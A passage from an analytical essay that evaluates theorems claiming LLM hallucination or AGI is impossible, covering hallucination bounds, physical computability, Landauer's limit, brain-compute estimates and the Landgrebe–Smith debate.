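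The weakness of the proof is that it defines the correct answers after the models, in order to contradict them. It shows that for every model there is some possible world in which the model is wrong, which leaves open whether every model is wrong in the actual world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that "there will always exist specific queries" on which a model hallucinates, however large or well trained it is. That is true if *f* is the function built in the proof, but nothing connects that function with the facts of geography or chemistry. Guerzhoy made much the same complaint about the Ingenia theorem.

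A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be right nearly always. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, and hardly anyone asks them. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that with enough good training data the probability of a hallucination can become negligible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies error rates in a harsher setting, where a program sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. If a higher rate of wrong strings is allowed, programs can handle strictly more collections of languages. For some collections, though, an opponent who picks the language and the examples can stop any given program from ever producing a correct string.

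Xu and colleagues make a stronger argument when they name particular tasks, because the right answers then don't depend on the model. No program can tell in every case whether one statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", follows from another. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps. But these limits apply to all computers and to people working with pencil and paper.

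Xu and colleagues allow that a model never hallucinates if it abstains on every question from outside its training data. If it answers even one, they say, that answer is wrong in some formal world. In this sense even a calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 is wrong, because there is a formal world where 3 + 8 is something else. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that get information about *f* from sources other than examples, such as a search engine or a database. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues likewise offer retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents, as one of two "escape routes" from their inevitability theorems.

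### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study how often a model trained in the usual way will be wrong. Their main theorem is about base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants. It assumes that the training text contains no errors.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. Now set the model a yes-or-no exam. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The model "accepts" a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the proportion of items it misjudges, the probability that it produces an error when it writes freely satisfies

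err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is the difference between the proportion of training texts it would accept and the proportion of its own output it would accept.

1. Because the exam is half valid texts and half errors, 2*m* is the share of valid texts the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.
2. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it accepts 10% of the errors, it therefore produces those errors at least 10% of the time.
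3. If it rejects 30% of valid texts, then at least 30% of its own output, give or take δ, consists of texts it would reject. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones among them make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output. The rest are errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the bound.

Writing correct statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. Recognising a correct birthday can be impossible, because a birthday cannot be worked out from other facts about a person. A model that has never seen the date can only guess among 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong.

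Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing to estimate the number of such facts. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a billion training examples, the exact theorem lowers this bound by about one percentage point plus δ. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

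The bound is informative only if δ is small, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If raising or lowering the probabilities of all texts above the threshold together would improve the model's predictions of its training text, training would move them in that direction.

Other errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task. The trigram models of the 1980s chose each word based only on the two before it. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A newer example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, perhaps because it receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably finds the single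 D.

A system can escape this theorem by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in their sense because its output doesn't resemble the training text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because nobody can find the answers to some questions.

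Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because of how they are tested (the *Nature* version of their paper is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). They looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday scores a point once in 365 tries, while one that says "I don't know" scores nothing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Developers can change how they score models, so this part of the problem isn't a theoretical limit.

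### Karpowicz's auction of ideas

A model that had learned everything it needed might still combine its knowledge badly. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. He wants the auction to meet four conditions: every part reports its knowledge truthfully, the charges and credits for contributions add up to zero, every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows.

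Economists proved in the 1970s that in a truthful and efficient auction, the money paid in often cannot equal the money paid out. Karpowicz extends this to language models, proving that no mechanism has all four properties if the model's parts "contest" a relevant fact, which roughly means that all of them contain it and compete to express it. A mechanism can have all four if each part has its own separate facts, or if some available answer expresses the whole relevant truth.

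A second theorem concerns parts that output probabilities. Suppose two parts with equal weight give the actual next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so their combined forecast gives it 0.5. The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The parts' penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the combined forecast's penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz calls the difference of 0.51 excess confidence, and it appears whenever the parts give the outcome different probabilities.

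However, nothing in this example is false. A forecast of 0.5 is a sensible compromise, and averaging forecasts is a common way to improve them. Karpowicz writes that the gap is "bookkeeping, not a verdict", that in the transformer it depends on how one divides the network into parts, and that he has not proved that every model or every query must fail. "Hallucination control" in his title therefore means having all four properties at once, which is far more than not stating falsehoods.

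Abstaining prevents false statements but doesn't satisfy Karpowicz's four properties. In his example, a model is asked about talks between two countries. It has information that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about what happened. The reply "I don't have information about the outcome" is true but leaves out the country's aim, which is useful. A reply that also states this aim is true and uses all the model's information about the talks. Karpowicz counts it as a compromise only because people may find it less satisfying than a confident, made-up answer.

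### Do agents have a complexity ceiling?

Sikka and Sikka draw a stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of computation in a forward pass, which they put at about *N*²·*d* operations, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is how many numbers represent each token. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size *n*, smaller than *N*, that takes on the order of *n*³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also apply the theorem to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, and to agents that check other agents' work. Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company Infosys, as telling a journalist, "There is no way they can be reliable".

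The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved within a larger time limit but not within a sufficiently smaller one. The theorem is correct, but Sikka and Sikka themselves describe *N*²·*d* as the computation needed to choose one token, so it is not the limit for a whole answer. One of their examples is listing every string of *k* tokens from a given set, which for a set of two means 2ᵏ strings. A model that wrote out the list would make at least one pass per string. It might run out of space or make a mistake, but the *N*²·*d* limit would not stop it from finishing.

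The paper's numbers don't fit the theorem either. Since *n* is smaller than *N*, a task of *n*³ steps can exceed *N*²·*d* only if *N* is larger than *d*. In the Llama model measured in the paper, *d* is 3,072, so for any prompt shorter than 3,072 tokens, a cubic task needs fewer steps than the paper's estimate for one pass. The formula also omits most of the operations. For 17 tokens it gives less than a million, whereas the paper reports 109 billion, most of which come from multiplying by the model's roughly three billion stored numbers.

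They also confuse the time needed to solve a problem with the time a slow method takes. They say an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to verify the shortest round trip through 20 cities, but this holds only if the agent can't use a better method than trying every route, a condition they state. A method from 1962 takes about 400 million steps, and specialised programs have proved that routes through tens of thousands of cities are the shortest. Xu and colleagues illustrate the general point with the Fibonacci numbers, which take exponential time to compute by one simple method and linear time by another.

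Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape, for two reasons. The first is that each step is still a forward pass with the same bound. But the basic step of a Turing machine is far simpler, and Turing machines can compute anything that is computable. Their second reason is better. A model has a budget of tokens, and some tasks need more steps than any budget allows. This limit on resources is real, but engineers can raise the budget or let the model run a program. Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models working together can do more than one, and they mention attempts to combine models with more rigorous software. An agent that can run code is already such a combination. (A later section looks at puzzle experiments they cite, in which reasoning models broke down as the puzzles grew.)

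### A theorem about one's own limits

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) argues that no AI system can discover on its own that it has limits. He describes a system as a finite set of symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. For example, two rules for addition turn 0 + *x* into *x* and let the system work out sums of particular numbers. But no rule applies to the expression *a* + *b* when *a* and *b* are names that don't appear in the rules. Buono calls such an expression frozen. He argues that the system can never derive the statement that frozen expressions exist, because its rules act on expressions and not on themselves. He then uses Gödel's method to build a sentence about this limit that the system can neither prove nor disprove. In his view, a system can understand such a theorem if somebody communicates it, but cannot originate it.

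Gödel's theorem is the sound part of this argument. Buono's additional claim that rules acting on expressions cannot produce knowledge about the rules conflicts with Gödel's code numbers, which let a system with the usual axioms of arithmetic reason about its own proofs. Such a system can even prove that, if it is consistent, it is incomplete. Buono also wrongly claims that a program can always decide whether a statement is derivable, because it can list all possible derivations. The program will find a derivation if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none. A general method for deciding whether statements are derivable would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

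The theorem also requires a system that is consistent and can describe its own derivations. Buono addresses the objection that language models may not meet the second condition, but their consistency is at least as doubtful. A chatbot may affirm a statement in one conversation and deny it in the next, so its outputs are not the theorems of a consistent system. A chatbot can also easily write that it has limits. Buono could answer that it learned this from people. Today's models are trained on plenty of text about Gödel, so nobody can use them to test whether a machine could have had the idea first.

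### From one pass to every computer

Only the TC0 bound and the fixed count of operations are limits on a single forward pass. They matter when a model has to answer immediately, but they don't apply to a model that writes at length. This explains why a model may fail at a task and then succeed when it writes out its working.

A language model that writes out its steps is still limited by the information and the number of tokens available to it. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies as long as the model imitates its training text and answers every question. If the model may abstain, the bound no longer implies that it must state falsehoods, but it still won't know a birthday it has never seen. Searching a database can supply the date, and running a program can save tokens.

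Tools don't remove the limits of undecidability and intractability, which apply to every computer. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps is subject to them just as any other polynomial-time program is.

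## The case that no law of physics or mathematics stands in the way

People who think AGI is possible in principle point out that undecidability and intractability limit every computer but did not prevent human intelligence from evolving. A human brain is made of ordinary atoms, weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. At least one arrangement of matter can therefore produce general intelligence, so any supposed proof that no physical system can do this must contain a mistake.

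Landgrebe and Smith accept this, because they are materialists. But the argument needs another step before it applies to computers, since a computer that simulates a stomach does not digest anything. Intelligence is different from digestion, at least if it is judged by results, because a simulated brain could give real answers to real questions. It is still unknown whether a computer can simulate everything in a brain that affects those answers.

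### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by rote. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a similar claim about matter in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He conjectured that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. If the system behaves randomly, the computer only has to match the probabilities.

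A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics because a position can take any value in a continuous range, while the machine starts with only a finite string of symbols on its tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory consists of qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one where any measurement has only finitely many possible results).

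He left open whether every finite system in nature is of this kind. The theory of black holes suggests that it is, since it limits the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area *A* to

*N* = exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*)

where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant and *ħ* the reduced Planck constant. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, about the size of a head, *N* has some 5 × 10⁶⁷ digits, but it is finite.

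A quantum computer can solve some problems faster than an ordinary one, but it cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) explain in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* that anyone could use pen and paper to work out what a quantum computer does by multiplying tables of numbers, though very inefficiently. So if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, an ordinary computer can also simulate a brain to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory.

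Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument against them in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*) turns the state of a closed system into its state a time *t* later. *H*, called the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate these changes to any accuracy. So nothing in principle prevents the simulation of a brain.

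### Theorems about physics, and physics that no computer could follow

Step 3 depends on a conjecture, but in 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved a closely related theorem: a computer can predict any world that meets certain conditions. In Arrighi and Dowek's version, the laws must be the same everywhere and at all times, a finite region must have only finitely many possible states, and influences must travel at a limited speed. At the start, everything outside some finite region must be in a standard resting state.

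The proof divides space into equal cubes. Each cube has finitely many possible states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of nearby cubes, so a finite table can list every case. If a cube had two possible states and only its 26 immediate neighbours mattered, the table would have 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million. The same table applies to every cube at every step, so a computer can apply it repeatedly to find the state of the whole world at any later step.

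Gandy's condition about finitely many states is false in quantum physics, where even one qubit has a continuous range of states. Arrighi and Dowek replace it with finite-dimensional state spaces and exclude uncomputable constants, such as a number whose digits encode which programs stop. With these and a few other changes, they prove a quantum version of the theorem. It establishes that worlds meeting its conditions are computable, but it remains a conjecture that our world meets them.

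Conditions like these are necessary because the basic rules of quantum mechanics do not exclude uncomputable processes. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of an operation that takes a whole number *i* and a bit, and flips the bit exactly when program number *i* halts. The rules require only that an operation be "unitary", which implies that it can run backwards, and this operation is unitary. A laboratory that could perform it could solve the halting problem.

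Penrose concluded from his Gödelian argument that understanding is not a computation. His conclusion requires some real process in the brain to be uncomputable. Deutsch agrees that uncomputable physics is logically possible and that people could test it. For instance, a theory might predict that a certain device reports within a second whether any given program stops. If the device reported that a program never stops, and the program later stopped on an ordinary computer, the theory would be wrong.

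If Penrose is right that brains depend on such a process, step 3 fails and no conventional computer can fully imitate a person. Engineers might still create another kind of artificial intelligence by building the process into a machine. Deutsch points out that people could in principle use any system with uncomputable dynamics to compute the function it depends on. No experiment has yet found evidence of an uncomputable process in the brain or anywhere else.

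### What a neural network can represent

A second argument for the possibility of AGI comes from the mathematics of neural networks. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, perhaps a large enough network can represent it. The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different forms around 1990, concerns networks with a single hidden layer:

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*A* · *x* + *b*)

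Here *x* is a list of input numbers. *A* and *C* are tables of adjustable numbers, *b* is an adjustable list, and σ is a fixed curve that the network applies to each of the *k* numbers in its hidden layer. Let σ be continuous but not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function *f*, every closed and bounded region *K* of inputs and every margin ε > 0, there are some *k*, *A*, *b* and *C* for which

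‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < ε for all *x* in *K*

In words, some network of this form stays as close to *f* as you like throughout the region. For example, a network can approximate *f*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1 using a σ that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph consists of straight pieces, and each additional hidden unit can add a bend. Ten pieces of equal width come within 0.0025 of the curve everywhere, and 100 come within 0.000025.

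The theorem gives no practical limit on the network's size. Splitting the range of one input into ten pieces is easy, but doing the same for each of 100 inputs produces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Landgrebe and Smith also point out that the theorem guarantees only that suitable values exist, not that training on finite data will find them. This is the most important restriction. For example, a network that decrypts a given cipher exists, but nobody expects training on examples of encrypted messages to find it.

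They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas complex systems have open, shifting domains. This is less of a problem than it sounds. For photographs with a fixed number of pixels and a limited range of brightness, the region *K* includes every picture anyone could take, even of things nobody has invented yet. A photograph of a new invention is therefore still inside *K*, but in a part for which the network had no training examples, so the problem is again one of training.

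The function also doesn't have to change whenever the world does. The right answer to "Who is the world chess champion?" changes every few years, but the rule "name the latest winner of the title" stays the same, and a network whose input includes recent news could apply it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that capacity to represent functions "is not the bottleneck", but they doubt whether anyone can specify or learn the right function.

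### Landgrebe and Smith's answers to the simulation argument

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith object that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is unproven and that modern physics, which offers only very incomplete models of nature, does not support it. They are right that it is unproven, so the simulation argument does not prove that AGI is possible. But the lack of a proof does not make AGI impossible, and the argument needs much less than the full principle. It needs a computer to simulate warm, wet tissue well enough to produce intelligent behaviour, which does not require simulating black holes or the first moments of the universe.

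Their more serious objection is that nobody could give the simulation the information it needs. It would require the Hamiltonian and initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. This objection rules out simulating the brain particle by particle. An ordinary computer could not even store the state directly, because describing just 300 qubits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could hold such a state, but nobody could measure it in a living brain.

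The Hamiltonian is the smaller part of the problem, because for ordinary matter it consists almost entirely of the energy of moving electrons and nuclei and the electrical forces between them. The initial state of an AGI would not have to copy a particular person at a particular moment. People stay intelligent after a cup of coffee puts around 3 × 10²⁰ molecules of caffeine into their bodies, and while heat constantly jostles every molecule in their brains. Intelligence therefore cannot depend on the exact state of every particle in the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, adds that the brain does more than produce intelligence, and that it is unclear how many of its processes engineers would need to emulate.

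Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but the original brain is not such a model either, and they write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. An exact simulation that received live sights and sounds would respond as the brain does, and would therefore be an AGI by their own definition. It would be confined to one path only if its makers had fixed all its inputs in advance.

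They also concede that they do not claim the dynamics of a complex system are "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the information needed to compute them. This weakens their claim that AGI is *mathematically* impossible. Being unable to measure 10²⁶ particles is a limit of physics or resources. It would support a mathematical impossibility only if mathematics also ruled out every other way to build a good enough model.

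Training is one such route, because engineers build a language model without writing down a brain's equations or measuring anyone's neurons. To rule out reaching AGI this way, Landgrebe and Smith must rely on their argument that the world keeps departing from the training data. That argument does not depend on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

### Landauer's limit

Physics might still prevent AGI if matching a brain took more energy than anyone could supply. The best-known limit of this sort is Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A computer that erases information must release heat, and the minimum for each bit is

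*E* = *k* · *T* · ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The result is nearly the same at body temperature.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, converts this into a maximum number of floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. With current multiplication circuits, which erase about 512 bits per operation, the maximum would be around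 10¹⁹.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. A program that adds two numbers but keeps one of them along with the sum erases nothing, because it can recover the other by subtracting. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank discusses "reversible" computers, which would work entirely this way. They would need extremely precise hardware, and nobody has built a practical one. The ultimate limits are much higher. Carlsmith cites a calculation that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

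### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith's main estimate starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals, called spikes, a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match human performance, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

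These figures could be higher if the branches of a neuron do complicated calculations of their own, or if the timing of signals matters to within microseconds. Carlsmith also looked at networks trained to predict the output of cells in the retina. Scaling these up to a whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations a second, but he regards this as weak evidence, since the networks may be larger than necessary and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

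A newer estimate is well above his main range. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and found that the groups settle into long, repeating patterns of electrical activity. Assuming that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns, they estimate a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They calculate that Landauer's limit for this much processing is 2.37 watts. They put the brain's actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, so it would be working at 79% of the best possible efficiency.

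That is very hard to reconcile with other evidence. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a figure of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information in blowflies, about 17 million times Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, which he expects is far from the theoretical limits. Ma and Guo's efficiency figure also depends on their high estimate of the brain's processing. If the brain performed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same calculation would put Landauer's limit at less than a thousandth of a watt.

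Estimates based on speculative quantum effects are even larger. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites an estimate that protein fibres might perform 10¹³ operations a second in each neuron, compared with 1,000 for the usual electrical mechanisms. With 86 billion neurons, that would come to nearly 10²⁴ operations a second. If each operation erased even one bit, the brain would need more than 100 times the power it has. Even if the fibres did work this fast, the brain would still be computable, though simulating it would take more computing.

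The table compares these estimates with two existing machines and the limit for 20 watts. The operations differ in precision, so only large differences are meaningful.

| | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹³ |
| V100, a graphics chip from 2017 | 10¹⁴ |
| Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ |
| High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku, a supercomputer from 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
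| Ma and Guo's maximum for the brain | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Landauer's limit for 20 watts, 8-bit operations | 9 × 10²⁰ |

Landauer's limit would allow a 20-watt machine to do almost a million times as much computing as a human brain needs, on Carlsmith's central figure. Present chips are far less efficient. A V100 draws 300 watts, and each of its operations uses about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Ten of them would reach 10¹⁵ operations a second using 3,000 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. *Information Thermodynamics* gives about 400,000 watts for the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project used for detailed simulations of brain tissue. These machines are wasteful compared with a brain, but a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. Even Ma and Guo's maximum corresponds to about 78,000 modern graphics chips, fewer than the largest AI data centres contain.

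Besides speed, a computer needs memory, fast connections and above all the right software. Training usually takes much more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations for each picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a human brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Developers have already used more than that to train single language models, but a brain also starts with whatever evolution has built into it.

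Computing power is of little use without the right model, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. Its 302 neurons would need only about 300 million operations a second, even at a million per neuron, the high end of Carlsmith's range. A cheap laptop can manage that. Yet Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that researchers had mapped all the worm's neural connections and still could not model its behaviour. Anyone trying to copy a nervous system faces the obstacle Landgrebe and Smith describe, which is not knowing how to model it.

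## Whether an AI must model the brain to match it

Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle that has kept people from copying the roundworm also rules out AGI. Their conclusion depends on the premises that engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software (A2) and that nobody can build a good enough model of a complex system (B2). In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published papers about their book together with their reply, and the most useful exchanges concern these premises.

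### The job and the mechanism

Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that AI researchers don't need to do what A2 requires. He distinguishes simulating a person from emulating one. A pocket calculator *simulates* a clerk who multiplies 47 by 36 if it gets the same answer by any method. It *emulates* the clerk only if it also follows the clerk's steps, carrying the same digits in the same order. Many imitations fall in between. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want only to simulate. He adds that there is no generic brain to copy, because human abilities vary widely, and that an AGI's abilities only have to fall within the human range.

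Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody understands how even a parrot copes with a new situation while looking for food, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. But Rapaport was asking why engineers need an emulation at all. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people still don't understand feathers but can fly. Landgrebe himself has praised AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into without simulating the folding, as one of the high points of human culture, though he notes that it does worse on proteins from families whose structures nobody has yet determined.

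In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith defend A2 more directly. They argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, because a psychiatric illness or a dose of a psychoactive drug does harm even though it disturbs only part of the brain's functioning. But this doesn't show that an AI must model the brain, just as a bird's inability to fly with a broken wing doesn't show that an aeroplane must copy a bird's wings. The brain can also survive some large losses. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children grow up able to hold conversations and do paid work.

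### Whether they ask for perfection

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect model. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on that premise. Their book supports both sides. Its definition of an adequate model, quoted in Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), allows errors that don't matter for the model's purpose. But Rapaport quotes other passages in which Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has.

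If the standard is that high, people fail it too. A machine could then miss it and still cope about as well as people do, which would be enough for AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition. If the standard is lower, B2 has to mean that even fairly good models are out of reach, and listing the ways in which models fall short of exactness is not enough to show that.

Rapaport even suggests that an AGI would *need* imperfect models, because a thinker with limited time has to ignore nearly everything. A balloon pilot who tried to follow every molecule of gas, for example, could never fly. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that the hard part is knowing what to ignore, because it changes from one situation to the next. The pilot can ignore the molecules but still has to watch for power lines. Rapaport does not explain how a machine would learn this. He argues only that people manage it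 with incomplete models, so complete ones cannot be required.

### No known method and no possible method

Rapaport finds two claims in B2, one that mathematicians currently know of no method for modelling complex systems well enough, and the other that no such method can exist. The argument depends on the second, but he thinks the book supports only the first. Its claims often cover only "any known type of mathematical model" or existing mathematics. The book even predicts that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but adds that leaders in the field have ruled out the major revolution that complex systems would require. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for this. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

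He also points out that the book's survey of known methods lists three types of logic that a computer can handle but omits several others, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's university have used in AI for about 40 years. The omission doesn't matter much in itself, but the book's case depends on having checked every option.

Landgrebe and Smith's general argument is that mathematics captures only regularities. This would also apply to methods nobody has invented yet, but it is too broad. Individual coin tosses are irregular, but large numbers of them are highly regular, and probability theory describes them well. Approximation can also be enough, as in Simon's example of NASA hitting an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away in 2022 without a general solution of the n-body problem.

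The meaning of "complex system" causes another difficulty. Rapaport complains that the book comes close to defining complex systems as ones that nobody can model predictively. B2 would then be true by definition, but nobody could call the brain a complex system without first showing that it cannot be modelled predictively. Landgrebe and Smith prefer to define complex systems by seven properties, and they write in their reply that having one of them is enough. A double pendulum is then a complex system because it is chaotic, even though its equations are short and accurate. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a logic system can approximate some natural systems well, such as the planets under gravity, so B2 needs an argument that the brain is not one of these.

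In a review of the book, Saba (2022) calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-like AI, but he doubts B1, the premise that engineers need a predictive mathematical model of whatever they emulate. He objects that people can build systems they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, but an ordinary computer can still run them. In their reply to two other critics, Landgrebe and Smith nearly concede the point. They say that engineers must be able to test a machine but don't always need mathematics to do it, since there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres. Engineers do have formulas for this, which they fit to measurements. Developers also train neural networks without a predictive mathematical model of what the networks emulate.

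### Hurricanes and drum machines

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can model a brain well enough to predict what it will do, but he denies that an AI needs such a model to match the brain's intelligence. Forecasters cannot predict days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model that produces realistic hurricanes. Insurers use such models to generate thousands of artificial storms and estimate their losses. A computer model of Simon's brain might likewise differ from him on every hard choice and still be as intelligent as he is.

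He adds that artificial networks are just as hard to copy. A slightly stronger link between two artificial neurons could change one decision, and the consequences of that decision could change many more. He also draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

Landgrebe and Smith's reply does not mention hurricanes or drum machines, although the objection based on them is the most damaging to their case. B1 requires predicting what "the system" does, which makes sense if the goal is a digital copy of a particular person. An AGI only has to behave as *some* intelligent person might. Landgrebe and Smith's account of conversation offers a possible answer. Artificial hurricanes are realistic because next year's storms will be much like last year's, whereas people keep finding new things to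 say and do. The disagreement is then about how well a machine handles novelty rather than how complex the brain is.

Simon's other objection concerns how people cope with complex systems such as the weather, the stock market and one another. As he reads it, Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper argues that people cope with these systems, but that a computer would need adequate models of them to do so, and none exist. Simon replies that this depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people don't cope. For example, they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, lose money on shares and vote for con men. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

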